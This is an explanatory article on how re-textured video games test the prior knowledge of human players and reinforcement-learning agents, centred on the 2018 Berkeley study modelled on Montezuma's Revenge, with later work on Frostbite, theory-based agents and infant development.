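# Re-textured video games as tests of what agents know, with the 2018 study modelled on Montezuma's Revenge

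## What is a re-textured game, and what can it test?

A re-textured game is a video game whose appearance has been changed while its rules, layout and way to win stay the same. Researchers use such games to find out how much a player relies on appearances. The player may be a person or an agent, meaning a program that observes an environment, chooses actions and may learn from the results. The best-known study of this kind, *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, 2018), found that new textures slowed people greatly, while a learning agent needed about as much practice as before on most versions. How to interpret that contrast depends on exactly what the re-texturing changes and what researchers measure afterwards.

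### States and pictures

In a simple example game, a figure stands in a room with a locked door at floor level and a ladder up to a ledge with a key on it. The player wins by bringing the key to the door.

The software that runs this game records at every moment where the figure stands and whether it has the key. This record is the game's state, and the player never sees it directly. The player has five actions (left, right, up, down, jump). A fixed set of rules, called the dynamics, determines the next state from the current state and the chosen action. For example, pressing up at the foot of the ladder raises the figure one rung, and pressing up elsewhere does nothing. The player receives a reward of 1 when the figure reaches the door with the key, and 0 at every other moment.

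Rendering is the mapping from the game's state to the image on the screen. The usual notation separates it from the rest of the game. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) start from a base game M = (S, A, r, T), where S is the set of states, A the actions, r the reward and T the dynamics. They then add an observation function φ<sub>θ</sub> that turns each state into what the player sees. The label θ specifies the drawing style, and the full game is the pair (M, φ<sub>θ</sub>). Re-texturing changes θ and leaves M the same.

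The same room can be drawn in two ways. In the ordinary version, the key, door and ladder are recognisable. In the re-textured version, the key is a blue square, the door is a green square and the ladder is a column of red blocks. Any sequence of button presses that wins one version also wins the other. Dubey and colleagues likewise kept the structure, reward and shortest path to the goal the same in their re-rendered games.

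Changing a game's dynamics while keeping its appearance is the reverse of re-texturing. For example, a ladder might look ordinary but require the player to climb it by alternating left and right presses. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) also changes the dynamics, varying physical properties such as gravity and friction between versions of a task while keeping the reward fixed.

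A new rendering can also destroy information. If the artist paints the key the same colour as the wall, the room looks the same whether or not the character has picked up the key. The player then struggles partly because information is missing, not only because the game looks unfamiliar. To test the effect of unfamiliar looks alone, a re-texturing has to keep different game states visually distinct.

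Even clean re-texturings vary a lot in severity. Song and colleagues split the picture into a part that stays constant across versions, such as the player's figure, the monsters and the items, and a part that varies, such as the background. The coloured blocks in the example room are harsher because they replace the objects the player has to find and use.

### What a player brings to the room

A person who sees the ordinary room hardly needs to experiment. The key's shape suggests what it is for. This is an example of semantics, which is what an object's appearance suggests that it is. The ladder looks climbable, and psychologists call such an apparent possibility for action an affordance. Both are examples of a prior, which is any knowledge or built-in assumption that a learner has before its first move in a game. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint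 Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) gives an everyday example. When the figure is on a ladder, a human player presses only up and down, knowing from real life that the other buttons won't help.

The coloured blocks remove much of this help, but not all of it. The player still expects unsupported things to fall and the left arrow to move the figure left. They may well also suspect that a lone blue square on a ledge is worth touching.

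Agents usually start such a game knowing far less. Most of those discussed here use reinforcement learning (RL), which is learning by trial and error to collect more reward. At each step the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, and its goal is to make the total reward as large as possible (Lintunen and Machado, 2026, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*). The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In the agents relevant here, a neural network computes the policy from the pixels on the screen. An agent that learns from scratch begins with random network weights, so its first moves in the room are close to random button presses. Such a network receives the drawing of a key as an array of numbers like any other. Once a reward arrives, training makes the choices that led to it more likely.

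The difficulty is getting that first reward. Suppose the shortest winning route through the room takes 12 presses. With five buttons, a random run of 12 presses matches that route about once in 244 million attempts (5 to the power of 12). Other routes also win, so the real odds are better, but they worsen quickly as the room grows. Researchers call a reward sparse when it comes this rarely. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) is about problems where an agent must take hundreds or more precise actions between rewards.

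### Montezuma's Revenge

The standard example of sparse reward is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game for the Atari 2600 console. The player steers a figure through a labyrinth of 24 rooms per level, climbing ladders, avoiding monsters and collecting keys that open doors. The example room above is a shrunken version of its opening. Hosu and Rebedea explain that to reach the first key, the figure has to go down two ladders, cross the screen on a suspended platform, jump over a monster and climb another ladder. Lintunen and Machado count about 70 decisions on that route, each a choice among 18 actions, and the score stays at zero until the figure collects the key. There is no penalty for standing still either, so the score gives an agent no incentive to explore.

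Because of this, agents that did well on other games failed at Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, an early deep RL agent that learned many other Atari games from pixels, has a median score of 0 in Lintunen and Machado's comparison, as do two stronger successors, Rainbow and IQN. The human reference score is 4,753. Since people could manage the game but otherwise capable agents could not get started, it was an obvious test for exploration methods, and researchers still use it as one.

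Agents have since mastered Montezuma's Revenge. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) reached a mean of 43,791 points without game-specific knowledge. When they gave the agent features such as the room number and the keys held, the mean rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) raised the mean without such knowledge to 196,312. During training, these methods explore by returning to saved moments of the game, which human players cannot do, but the finished agents play without that help. Lintunen and Machado's agent learns from one continuous stream of play. The median score of its five runs is 5,108, slightly above the human reference, and the mean is 4,187.

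Dubey and colleagues built their own platform game, modelled on the exploration problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and re-textured that game rather than the Atari original. In their game, the player had to fetch a key before reaching the door counted.

### Moving a trained agent

Every learner so far was new to the room. Suppose instead that an agent has already mastered the ordinary version, and somebody then swaps in the coloured blocks. Its network has never received such pictures. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it is tested on. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the problem never arose in much RL research, because benchmarks such as Atari tested an agent on exactly the game it had trained on.

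Whether there is a shift depends on the learner's history as well as on the game. An agent trained from scratch on the coloured blocks faces no shift when it plays that version, but an agent that has practised only on the ordinary room faces a large one. Unlike a randomly initialised network, a person always brings prior experience to the game, since even a first-time player has spent years around doors and ladders.

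### Three measurements

Writers often say that performance "drops" or "holds up" after a re-texturing, which can refer to three different quantities. The slowdown ratio concerns what a learner already knows before playing a game, while retention and savings concern what it learns from playing.

The slowdown ratio compares learning times for learners who are new to the version they play:

*slowdown ratio = learning time from scratch on the altered game ÷ learning time from scratch on the original*

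Suppose a fresh agent needs 4.0 million actions to master the ordinary room, and another fresh agent needs 4.4 million to master the version with coloured blocks. The ratio is 4.4 ÷ 4.0 = 1.1. If first-time human players take 2 minutes on the ordinary room and 5 minutes on the blocks, their ratio is 2.5. Each player must play only one version, because practice on one would affect the time on the other, so Dubey and colleagues recruited a separate group of 120 people for each version of their main game. People who start "from scratch" are new to the game but still bring knowledge from elsewhere. The measurement is meant to detect such knowledge, since the ratio rises when the new pictures take away something useful that the learner already had.

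Retention looks at an agent that has finished training on the original. The experimenter runs it on the altered game with no further training, a procedure called zero-shot transfer, and compares scores after subtracting what random play would earn:

*retention = (zero-shot score on the altered game − random score there) ÷ (score on the original − random score there)*

Suppose the trained agent opens the door in 90% of its attempts in the ordinary room and 30% with the coloured blocks, while random play succeeds in 10%. Retention is (30 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10) = 0.25. Dividing 30 by 90 would give 0.33, but that would credit the agent with successes due to luck. The same 10 is subtracted from both scores because random actions don't depend on what is on the screen, so a pure re-texturing doesn't change random play's expected score. Atari researchersRescale scores in a similar way when they report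 human-normalised scores, with random play set to 0 and a human reference score set to 1. Retention uses the agent's own score in the ordinary room instead of the human score.

A common alternative is the generalisation gap, the training score minus the test score, which here is 60 percentage points. Kirk and colleagues warn against relying on it alone. An agent that plays at random in both versions has a gap of zero, and so looks as if it had generalised perfectly. Retention is undefined for such an agent because its denominator is zero. That seems more appropriate, since the agent had no skill to retain.

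Savings asks whether the earlier training helps the agent to learn the altered game, even if its first attempts there go badly. The experimenter continues to train the agent on the new version, which is called fine-tuning, and counts how long it takes to reach the standard set for a fresh agent:

*savings = 1 − (fine-tuning time on the altered game ÷ learning time from scratch on the altered game)*

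If the agent from the ordinary room masters the coloured blocks after 1.1 million further actions, where a fresh agent needs 4.4 million, savings are 1 − 1.1 ÷ 4.4 = 0.75. A value of 0 means the earlier training didn't help. The value is negative if old habits interfere and fine-tuning takes longer than starting afresh. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* recounts how Hermann Ebbinghaus, a founder of the experimental study of memory, measured how much faster he could relearn a list of syllables than he had originally learned it. His formula has the same form, but he relearned the same list, whereas the agent here learns an altered game.

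Retention and savings both measure transfer, which Taylor and Stone (2009) describe in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* as experience on one task improving learning on a related one. The two measures can differ. The agent above could have opened the door no more often than random play when it first encountered the blocks, for a retention of 0, and still have relearned the room in a quarter of the usual time.

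Savings also depend on whether the earlier training is counted. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) distinguishes weak transfer, which leaves it out, from strong transfer, which includes it. The formula above measures weak transfer. With the earlier training included, the agent took 5.1 million actions (4.0 million on the ordinary room and 1.1 million on the blocks), compared with 4.4 million for an agent trained only on the blocks. Reusing an agent therefore helps if it has already been trained, but anyone who wants only the block version would do better to start there.

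## What did the 2018 study do, and what did it find?

Dubey and colleagues ran their main experiments on two platform games. In the smaller one, a robot has to reach a princess. In the larger one, the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door. People played both games, but the RL agent played only the smaller one. The best-known human result, an average of about 20 minutes on a heavily altered version, comes from the larger game. Most comparisons between people and the agent in this study therefore use results from different games. The paper opens with the only two versions that both people and the agent played.

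### The robot and the princess

The smaller game has brick-like platforms joined by ladders, with fires and an angry pink creature in the way. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) published its code, which they had adapted from *Monster Kong*, a game in the PyGame Learning Environment, a library for testing agents. *Monster Kong* is a spinoff of *Donkey Kong* in which the player dodges fireballs, collects coins and rescues a princess. The player gains 5 points for a coin and 50 for the princess, and loses 25 for hitting a fireball. In the Berkeley version, the only reward comes at the end, when the robot reaches the princess.

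Forty people played this game with no manual and no hint about which figure they controlled. They finished in just under a minute, using about 3,000 inputs. Another forty played a version with new textures, which removed the cues to what things were and what a player could do with them. They finished in about 2 minutes, using about 6,500 inputs. The slowdown ratio in inputs is therefore 6,500 ÷ 3,000, or about 2.2.

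The software most likely counted one input for every frame in which a player held down a key, since players could hardly make 3,000 separate key presses a minute, or 50 a second. If so, the totals measure playing time more than the number of decisions.

Dubey and colleagues had difficulty finding an agent that could finish the game. A3C, a standard deep RL method at the time, was too slow because the reward was so sparse, so they used A3C-ICM, a variant with an added curiosity bonus. It needed about 4 million inputs to solve each of the two versions, so the slowdown ratio was about 1.

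The new textures roughly halved people's advantage over the agent, which needed about 1,300 times as many inputs as a person on the original game and about 600 times as many on the re-textured one. The large advantage that remained came from things these textures didn't change, including what players expect of gravity and the arrow keys.

### The key and the door

Dubey and colleagues designed the larger game to separate these kinds of knowledge, and made it hard enough that differences between versions would show clearly in how long people took. The player uses the arrow keys in a web browser to move a figure across platforms and ladders, past a pink slime and some spikes. Touching the slime, jumping on the spikes or falling below the lowest platform resets the game. To finish and earn a reward of 1, the player must take the key and then reach the door.

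The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. They earned $1 for finishing and had at most 30 minutes. They were told to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but were told nothing about the goal. Dubey and colleagues planned a separate group of 120 players for each of ten versions, or about 1,200 in total. They recorded each player's total time, number of deaths and the figure's position at every step. They also reported how many distinct game states players visited.

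Three of the altered versions concern the objects:

- **Masked semantics.** Blocks of uniform colour replace the objects and ladders. The blocks still stand out from the background, and the way the ladders connect the platforms still gives them away.
- **Reversed semantics.** The pictures are misleading. Coins and ice cream stand in for the slime and the spikes, so the dangerous things look attractive. Fire replaces the ladders, and the key and door look like spikes and enemies.
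- **Hidden objects.** This version starts from the one with masked semantics and covers every space on the platforms with a coloured block. Most of the blocks are decoys. The real objects look just as they did in the masked version, but they no longer stand out.

Two more concern the surroundings:

- **Masked affordances.** The objects keep their normal appearance, but random textures fill the empty space. These resemble the textures of the platforms and ladders, so the player can't easily see where the figure can stand, climb or fall.
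- **No visual similarity.** This version starts from the one with masked affordances and gives every platform and ladder a different look. A player who has found out that one texture is solid learns nothing about the next platform.

Another version masks all of these object priors together, hiding semantics, objects, affordances and similarity while leaving gravity and the arrow keys alone.

The remaining three versions keep the familiar artwork. In one, the ladders look normal, but the player climbs them by pressing up and then alternating between right and left. In another, the arrow keys are reversed, so left moves the figure right and down makes it jump. In the third, the whole game window is rotated by 90 degrees, so things fall sideways. The changed ladders and reversed keys alter the dynamics, so they are not re-texturings. The rotation changes only the picture, but Dubey and colleagues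 class it with physics because it affects the direction in which things fall.

The table gives the average results. The slowdown ratio divides each time by the 1.8 minutes of the original.

| Version | Time (minutes) | Slowdown ratio | Deaths | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Masked semantics | 4.3 | 2.4 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Reversed semantics | 6.1 | 3.4 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
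| Hidden objects | 7.7 | 4.3 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Masked affordances | 4.7 | 2.6 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| No visual similarity | 7.6 | 4.2 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Changed ladders | 3.6 | 2.0 | 6 | 5,942 |
| All object priors masked | about 20 | about 11 | about 40 | about 27,000 |
| Rotated gravity | about 3 | about 1.7 | more than original | more than original |
| Reversed keys | about 3 | about 1.7 | more than original | more than original |

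Every change made players take longer to finish the game. For the single changes, Dubey and colleagues report differences from the original at p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce gaps this large less than once in a hundred experiments. Players took longer with misleading pictures than with uninformative ones (6.1 minutes against 4.3, p < 0.05). Masking affordances slowed players about as much as masking semantics, and the difference was not significant. Completion times for rotated gravity and reversed keys also did not differ significantly.

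The three measures overlap, because the extra deaths and extra states in the altered versions mostly reflect the extra time people spent playing. Players of the original game visited about 1,700 new states per minute, and players of the version with hidden objects visited about 1,600. Players died roughly twice per minute in almost every version. People seem to have searched at much the same pace whatever the game looked like, but they had to search for longer in the altered versions.

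### Which knowledge mattered most?

Dubey and colleagues conclude that general priors matter more than specific ones. General priors are assumptions such as that distinct objects are worth visiting and that things which look alike behave alike. Specific priors include the knowledge that keys open doors. Players took over 7.5 minutes to finish the version without visible objects and the version without visual similarity, but under 5 minutes to finish those without semantics or affordances. The researchers rank objects first and similarity second, although the times for those two versions were almost the same. The significant difference between the two was in deaths, which averaged 20.2 without visible objects and 14.8 without visual similarity.

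The way they built the versions complicates this ranking. The game with hidden objects also lacks semantics, and the game without similarity also lacks affordance cues, so each of the two slowest times includes the cost of an earlier change. Subtracting step by step gives a more even picture:

- Masking semantics added 2.5 minutes to the original time, and hiding the objects added another 3.4.
- Masking affordances added 2.9 minutes, and removing similarity added another 2.9.

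By this measure, hiding objects still has the largest effect, but similarity matters as much as affordances. The layering would have been hard to avoid because an experimenter can't hide objects without first disguising what they are. A recognisable key would stand out even among hundreds of coloured blocks. The subtraction also has a weakness, since a cue may matter more once another has gone.

Players took about 20 minutes to finish the version with all object priors masked. If the delays from masking each prior separately simply added up, it would have taken them 1.8 + 2.5 + 3.4 + 2.9 + 2.9 = 13.5 minutes. One explanation is that people who lose one kind of cue rely on others, and this version left them few others to use. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

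The 20-minute figure is also less certain than the others. Many people gave up before the end, and Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep them playing. Those who quit were probably doing worse than those who stayed, so if the average covers only finishers, it understates how hard the version was. The 30-minute limit would also lower the average. The higher pay may also have changed how patiently people played. The result is good evidence of a very large slowdown, but the ratio of 11 is rough.

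A picture with misleading or unreadable details can be worse than almost no picture. *Human-level but not human-like*, a later paper by Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people who saw only their own location in the game finished much faster than people who saw a full picture that kept them from using their visual priors.

The 2018 paper also describes a harder version that masks object priors, reverses gravity and randomly reassigns the keys. Its creators had played an earlier version hundreds of times and still found this one extremely hard to finish. The paper gives no measured times for it, so it only illustrates what a learner without human priors faces.

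### The agent on altered versions of the small game

A simpler explanation for the human slowdown might be that there was more to look at, since filling a screen with coloured blocks makes the picture busier as well as removing useful knowledge. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that it is extremely difficult to mask priors without changing the visual complexity.

The researchers used an agent that learns from scratch to check whether the altered pictures slowed human players only because the players could no longer use what they knew about things like keys and ladders. The agent had no such knowledge to lose, so if it slowed down too, the pictures would have to be harder for some other reason.

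The larger game was too hard for the RL agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues made four altered versions of the smaller robot-and-princess game. These masked semantics, objects, affordances and similarity in turn, much as in the larger game. Neither A3C without the curiosity bonus nor breadth-first search, which systematically tries ever longer sequences of moves, came close to solving even the smaller game within 10 million steps.

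For each version of the game, Dubey and colleagues averaged five successful training runs of the curiosity agent, each with a different random seed. Masking semantics, objects or affordances made no significant difference to its learning time (p > 0.05). Without visual similarity, the agent needed nearly twice as many interactions as on the original. They attribute this to the agent's network, whose design builds in an assumption of visual similarity.

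The next table sets these results beside the human ones. Only the first row compares people and the agent on the same game.

| Change | People's slowdown ratio | Agent's result on the small game |
|---|---|---|
| New textures in the opening experiment | 2.2 in inputs (small game) | ratio of about 1 |
| Masked semantics | 2.4 (large game) | no significant difference |
| Hidden objects | 4.3 (large game) | no significant difference |
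| Masked affordances | 2.6 (large game) | no significant difference |
| No visual similarity | 4.2 (large game) | nearly 2 |
| All object priors masked | about 11 (large game) | not tested |

Dubey and colleagues also did not test the agent on the versions with reversed semantics, changed ladders, rotated gravity or reversed keys. They considered the test unnecessary for gravity and the keys because they regarded the visual input in those versions as unchanged.

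The comparison with the agent supports the study's main point about semantics, objects and affordances. The same kinds of change that slowed people by a factor of 2.4 to 4.3 had no detectable effect on the agent, so visual complexity is a less likely cause of the human slowdown. The evidence would be stronger if people had also played the four altered small games, since a change might matter more in a larger level with more objects to find. The agent did slow down when similarity was changed, so it is less clear whether people slowed down in that case because they could no longer use what they knew or because the picture was harder to process.

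Summaries often leave out the similarity result. Dubey and colleagues also left it out of their May 2018 workshop abstract, where they wrote that the RL agent's performance "does not change" when they remove prior information. Their full conference paper reports the similarity result as an exception.

### How the two games became one

The larger game shares only its exploration problem with *Montezuma's Revenge*. The smaller one resembles *Donkey Kong* and has no key. The agent never played any version of the game that took people 20 minutes.

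MIT Technology Review blurred these distinctions when it reported on the study in March 2018. It introduced the robot-and-princess game as based on *Montezuma's Revenge* and correctly reported that the first forty players took about a minute and 3,000 actions. But it then described the re-textured versions as if they were all versions of that same game, and said that human times rose "from a minute to over 20 minutes".

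The article's one-minute figure comes from the small game and its 20-minute figure from the large one, where people took 1.8 minutes on the original. The published paper's abstract correctly gives a rise from 2 minutes to over 20. Mixing the two games nearly doubles the apparent effect, from a factor of about 11 to a factor of 20. The article also gives the impression that the agent faced the hardest version and learned it as fast as ever, because it says that machines "plod along in exactly the same way" when games make no use of human knowledge. Further down, it says more carefully that removing the information *usually* makes no difference to the machine.

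The article also gets the pay wrong. In the paper, pay rose to $2.25 for the version with all object priors masked, but the article links the rise to masking only the concept of an object, which resulted in an average time of 7.7 minutes.

The article also converts the agent's 4 million inputs into 37 hours of continuous play, assuming 30 inputs per second. The forty human players, who finished the game in a minute, produced about 50 inputs per second. At that rate, the agent's inputs would take about 22 hours.

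Slashdot's *Why Humans Learn Faster Than AI* reposted the article's opening, including the mistaken line about *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The mistake affects which later results seem relevant to the study. Agents have since reached very high scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but they trained and played with the game's usual graphics. Those scores show progress on exploration under sparse reward, but not how the same agents would have learned with the key disguised as a coloured block, the kind of change Dubey and colleagues tested.

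## Why did people slow down?

A person who starts an unfamiliar game has to find out which parts of the screen matter. Their knowledge of keys, ladders and platforms lets them skip most of the places they could try. When new textures hide what the objects are, the player has to try many more places.

### How a prior shortens the search

Suppose a level has 200 places that the figure can reach. Ten of them hold visible objects, one of which is the key. A player who recognises the key goes straight to it, which takes 1 visit. If the objects are plain coloured blocks, the player can still ignore the 190 empty places but has to try the blocks in an arbitrary order. The key is equally likely to be at any point in that order, so finding it takes an average of (1 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.5 visits. If the objects look the same as their surroundings, the key could be in any of the 200 places, and the average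 rises to (1 + 200) ÷ 2 = 100.5 visits.

Here, knowing what a key looks like saves 4.5 visits, while knowing that distinct objects are worth a visit saves 95. The general prior saves more because it rules out the empty places, which far outnumber the objects. In a level with 150 objects instead of ten, the general prior would save only 25 visits, and recognising the key would save 74.5. So which prior matters most depends partly on the level.

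Affordances help the player work out which places the figure can reach. If random textures fill the empty space, the player can't tell the 200 reachable places from hundreds of others where the figure would fall. Similarity lets the player apply the result of one trial to everything that looks the same. In a level with five matching platforms and five matching ladders, the player only has to test one of each, but would have to test all ten if they all looked different.

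Order also matters in the larger game in the 2018 study, because the door does nothing until the player has the key. A player might visit the ten blocks in a random order, then repeat that order if the game hasn't ended. Half the time, the key comes before the door and the player finishes after an average of 7.3 visits. Otherwise, the player needs a second round and finishes after an average of 13.7. The overall average is 10.5 visits, compared with 2 for someone who recognises both objects.

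Hiding the objects makes the search for the key in the example 18 times as long, but it raised players' average completion time only from 4.3 minutes to 7.7. A figure walking along a platform touches everything on it, so people could try many places in little extra time. They also spent time climbing and jumping, which takes a while even when you know where to go.

### What players did differently

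Dubey and colleagues looked for signs of this longer search in the players' recorded movements. If players can infer the goal from the pictures, they should fetch the key before going to the door. Nearly all players did this in the original game, but only 42 of 120 reached the key first when semantics were masked.

That is 35%, clearly below the 50% that the random rounds above would give. The layout probably put the door in more people's path than the key. The result is still strong evidence that the pictures guided people's routes, because almost everyone went to the key first in the original game, which had the same layout.

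The researchers also measured the share of total playing time that players spent getting from the key to the door. This share rose when the game masked semantics, and rose further when decoy blocks hid the objects, so players slowed down more on this stretch than in the rest of the game. A player who has just picked up a recognisable key knows to look for a door. With coloured blocks, the player has to guess which one to try next, and with decoys the player doesn't even know where the candidates are.

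To study the effects of affordances and similarity, Dubey and colleagues measured how many steps players took to first reach each height on the screen. The door is at the top, so height is a rough measure of progress. They expected steady progress in the original game. When affordances were masked, they expected players to start slowly while working out which textures were solid, then climb quickly. Without similarity, they expected players to stay slow to the end, because nothing learned on one platform would help with the next. The results matched these predictions.

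Random textures fill the background in both altered versions, but players sped up in the one where platforms still looked alike. This suggests that screen clutter alone did not slow people down. In the version that masked all object priors together, Dubey and colleagues describe people's paths as almost completely random.

### The blurred Frostbite experiment

An earlier experiment on an actual Atari game seems to contradict these results. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, studied *Frostbite*, a game in which the player hops across moving ice floes to build an igloo. They blurred the birds, fish, crabs and clams so that players could see that something was there but not what it was. Before playing, one group read the game's original manual and another watched a video, less than a minute and a half long, of someone else playing fairly well.

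The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and had not played *Frostbite* before. Apart from any manual or video, the researchers told them only the controls (arrow keys and space bar). The table shows their scores in their first game.

| Condition | Players | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal picture | 71 | 356 | 167 to 545 |
| Blurred objects | 63 | 417 | 216 to 618 |
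| Watched the video first | 72 | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |
| Read the manual first | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |

Blurring made no significant difference (p = 0.663), and the blurred group even scored slightly higher. The manual and the video both raised scores significantly. Tsividis and colleagues took this as support for their view that knowledge about specific things such as birds and ice plays a minimal role in how quickly people learn these games. They thought people relied mostly on more general priors, such as the assumption that the world consists of objects with learnable properties.

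This may be consistent with the 2018 study because an object's appearance in *Frostbite* is a poor guide to its role. As Tsividis and colleagues point out, a bird could be something to eat or something that attacks. In the game it pushes the player, which real birds are too light to do to a person, so a newcomer gains little from recognising it. In the 2018 study's platform game, by contrast, the key opens the door and the spikes hurt, as the pictures suggest.

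The blurring also left most priors intact. The water, ice floes and igloo stayed clearly recognisable, so players could still see where to stand and what they were building. The smudges stood out as objects, and things of the same kind still looked alike, with birds in light blue and fish in green. The nearest equivalent in the 2018 study, the version with masked semantics, was harsher because it disguised the key and the door, the two objects a player needs to win. *Frostbite* also gives players early feedback by awarding points from the first successful jumps, while the platform game gives no reward until the end.

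The *Frostbite* result is also imprecise. The confidence intervals in the table imply that the true effect of blurring could be anything from a loss of about 215 points, or 60% of the normal score, to a gain of about 337. The experiment therefore did not find an effect of semantics, but it can't rule out a large one.

The manual's effect is the clearest result, and it helps explain the others. The manual described what the objects do and what the goal is, which the pictures didn't reveal. Players who read it scored about five times as much as those who didn't, so knowing what objects do was very valuable in *Frostbite* too. This also makes it less likely that the people who watched the video were merely copying a successful sequence of moves.

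Later experiments found similar benefits from written advice when the pictures were uninformative. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, had people play ten games made of coloured squares. Advice from an earlier player cut the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25. The advice helped most in games with hard-to-guess rules or several hazards, and least in games that mainly required quick reactions. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021), people passed messages down a chain of players, and those later in the chain did better.

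### Learning from coloured blocks

If people rely mainly on general priors, they should still learn quickly when objects have no recognisable appearance. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tested 300 people on 90 simple games, with 20 people per game. Every object was a block of a single colour, and the colours varied between players so that associations such as red with danger could not help. People typically learned a game within a few minutes, or several hundred actions. This shows that people can learn quickly without semantic cues, but no group played with ordinary pictures, so the experiment could not measure how much faster people would have learned with them.

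The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) goes further by excluding letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". It limits its games to basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and agents with goals. In the foundation's tests, people could solve every game.

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to think aloud while playing these games and collected 144 successful runs. They compared when each rule first took effect with when the player first understood it. The player understood the rule before seeing it in action in only 57 of 1,425 cases (4.0%). For example, one player identified a green endpoint as the goal and headed for it. The figure may be too low, since people don't say everything they think, but it suggests that players of such abstract games seldom work out the rules in advance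 from their priors. Priors probably help more with deciding what to try and how to interpret the result.

Tsividis and colleagues built this idea into a program called EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent). They call the approach theory-based reinforcement learning because the agent tries to learn an explicit theory of how the game works. The approach draws on *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), which conjectures that a competent *Frostbite* player could switch to a new goal with little or no extra practice. The player could do so by using a mental model of the game to plan.

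EMPA's theory of a game lists the kinds of object, what happens when two kinds touch, and how the player wins or loses. With ten kinds of object there are more than 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> possible theories. The agent compares them using Bayes' rule:

*p(theory | what happened) ∝ p(what happened | theory) × p(theory)*

A theory gains support when it predicts what the agent observes. EMPA starts by treating all the theories it can express as equally likely, so its prior knowledge lies mainly in which theories it can't express. For instance, it can't express a theory in which two blue blocks follow different rules, or one in which an object affects another from a distance. These restrictions correspond closely to the similarity prior and the object prior.

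They also make exploration efficient. EMPA looks for pairs of object kinds that it has never seen touch and plans a route to bring them together. If the ten blocks in the earlier example came in four colours, it would need to touch only one block of each colour. After picking something up, it treats its earlier tests as out of date and tries the other objects again. Once it has the key, it therefore goes back to the door that did nothing the first time.

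EMPA chooses its actions by simulating their outcomes under its best current theory. It rewards itself for partial progress, such as getting closer to an object it needs, so it can plan even when the game gives no reward for a long time.

Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency by multiplying the fraction of levels completed by the number completed per step. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and it beat people on roughly two-thirds of them. Double DQN, a variant of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. In one game, the player has to avoid fast-moving creatures and collect a key before an exit opens. People and EMPA could finish it within 500 steps, but Double DQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and hadn't reached the fifth after a million. EMPA failed badly in games that required a long sequence of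 steps before the first win when the researchers replaced its exploration with partly random actions.

EMPA shows that general priors and planning are enough to learn these games about as fast as people do. It is weaker evidence that people learn in the same way, although EMPA and people divided their time among useful, harmful and neutral objects in similar proportions. The program also had considerable help. It was given a list of objects and their positions rather than an image, and was told from the start which object it controlled and which were walls. The researchers wrote the games in the same description language that EMPA uses for its theories. They acknowledge that they do not know how well the approach would work in environments that fit its assumptions less closely. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, 2025) introduces a successor, TheoryCoder, which uses a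 large language model to write the game's rules as a Python program.

People also seem to have more specific expectations than EMPA. It has no built-in assumption that games usually have just one way to win, so it may keep looking for others after finding one. Pouncy and Gershman (2022), in *Inductive biases in theory-based reinforcement learning*, found that people favour some theories because of their content as well as their structure. Adding these preferences to a theory-based agent made its learning more human-like. Pouncy and Gershman call them semantic biases, but "semantic" here refers to the content of a theory about a game, not to what an object's picture suggests.

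### Do the priors that infants acquire first matter most?

Dubey and colleagues noticed that their ranking of priors matches the order in which children develop related abilities. They drew on earlier studies of infants:

- By about 2 months, infants expect objects to move as connected wholes.
- At 3 to 5 months, they begin to group things by similarity.
- At about 18 months, they can tell a step they can walk down from a cliff.
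- At 18 to 24 months, they become quick and accurate at recognising individual objects.

Players slowed down most when they could not use their priors about objects and similarity, which are also the priors children develop first. Dubey and colleagues therefore suggest that the earlier children acquire an object prior, the more important it is for playing video games.

The idea fits a broader theory in developmental psychology. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) summarises the proposal by the psychologists Spelke and Kinzler that people build later knowledge on a few systems that emerge early and deal with objects, actions, numbers and space. Knowledge that applies almost everywhere may be easier to acquire early and more useful in an unfamiliar game. People's success with coloured blocks is consistent with this.

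However, the match between the two rankings is weak evidence. The study built its two slowest versions on top of milder ones, so objects would tend to rank above semantics, and similarity above affordances, anyway. After subtracting the slowdown from the earlier change, similarity and affordances have equal effects, even though infants develop the related abilities more than a year apart.

The comparison also covers just four priors. Objects and similarity are almost tied, as are semantics and affordances, so the finding is only that one pair comes before the other, which would happen by chance one time in six.

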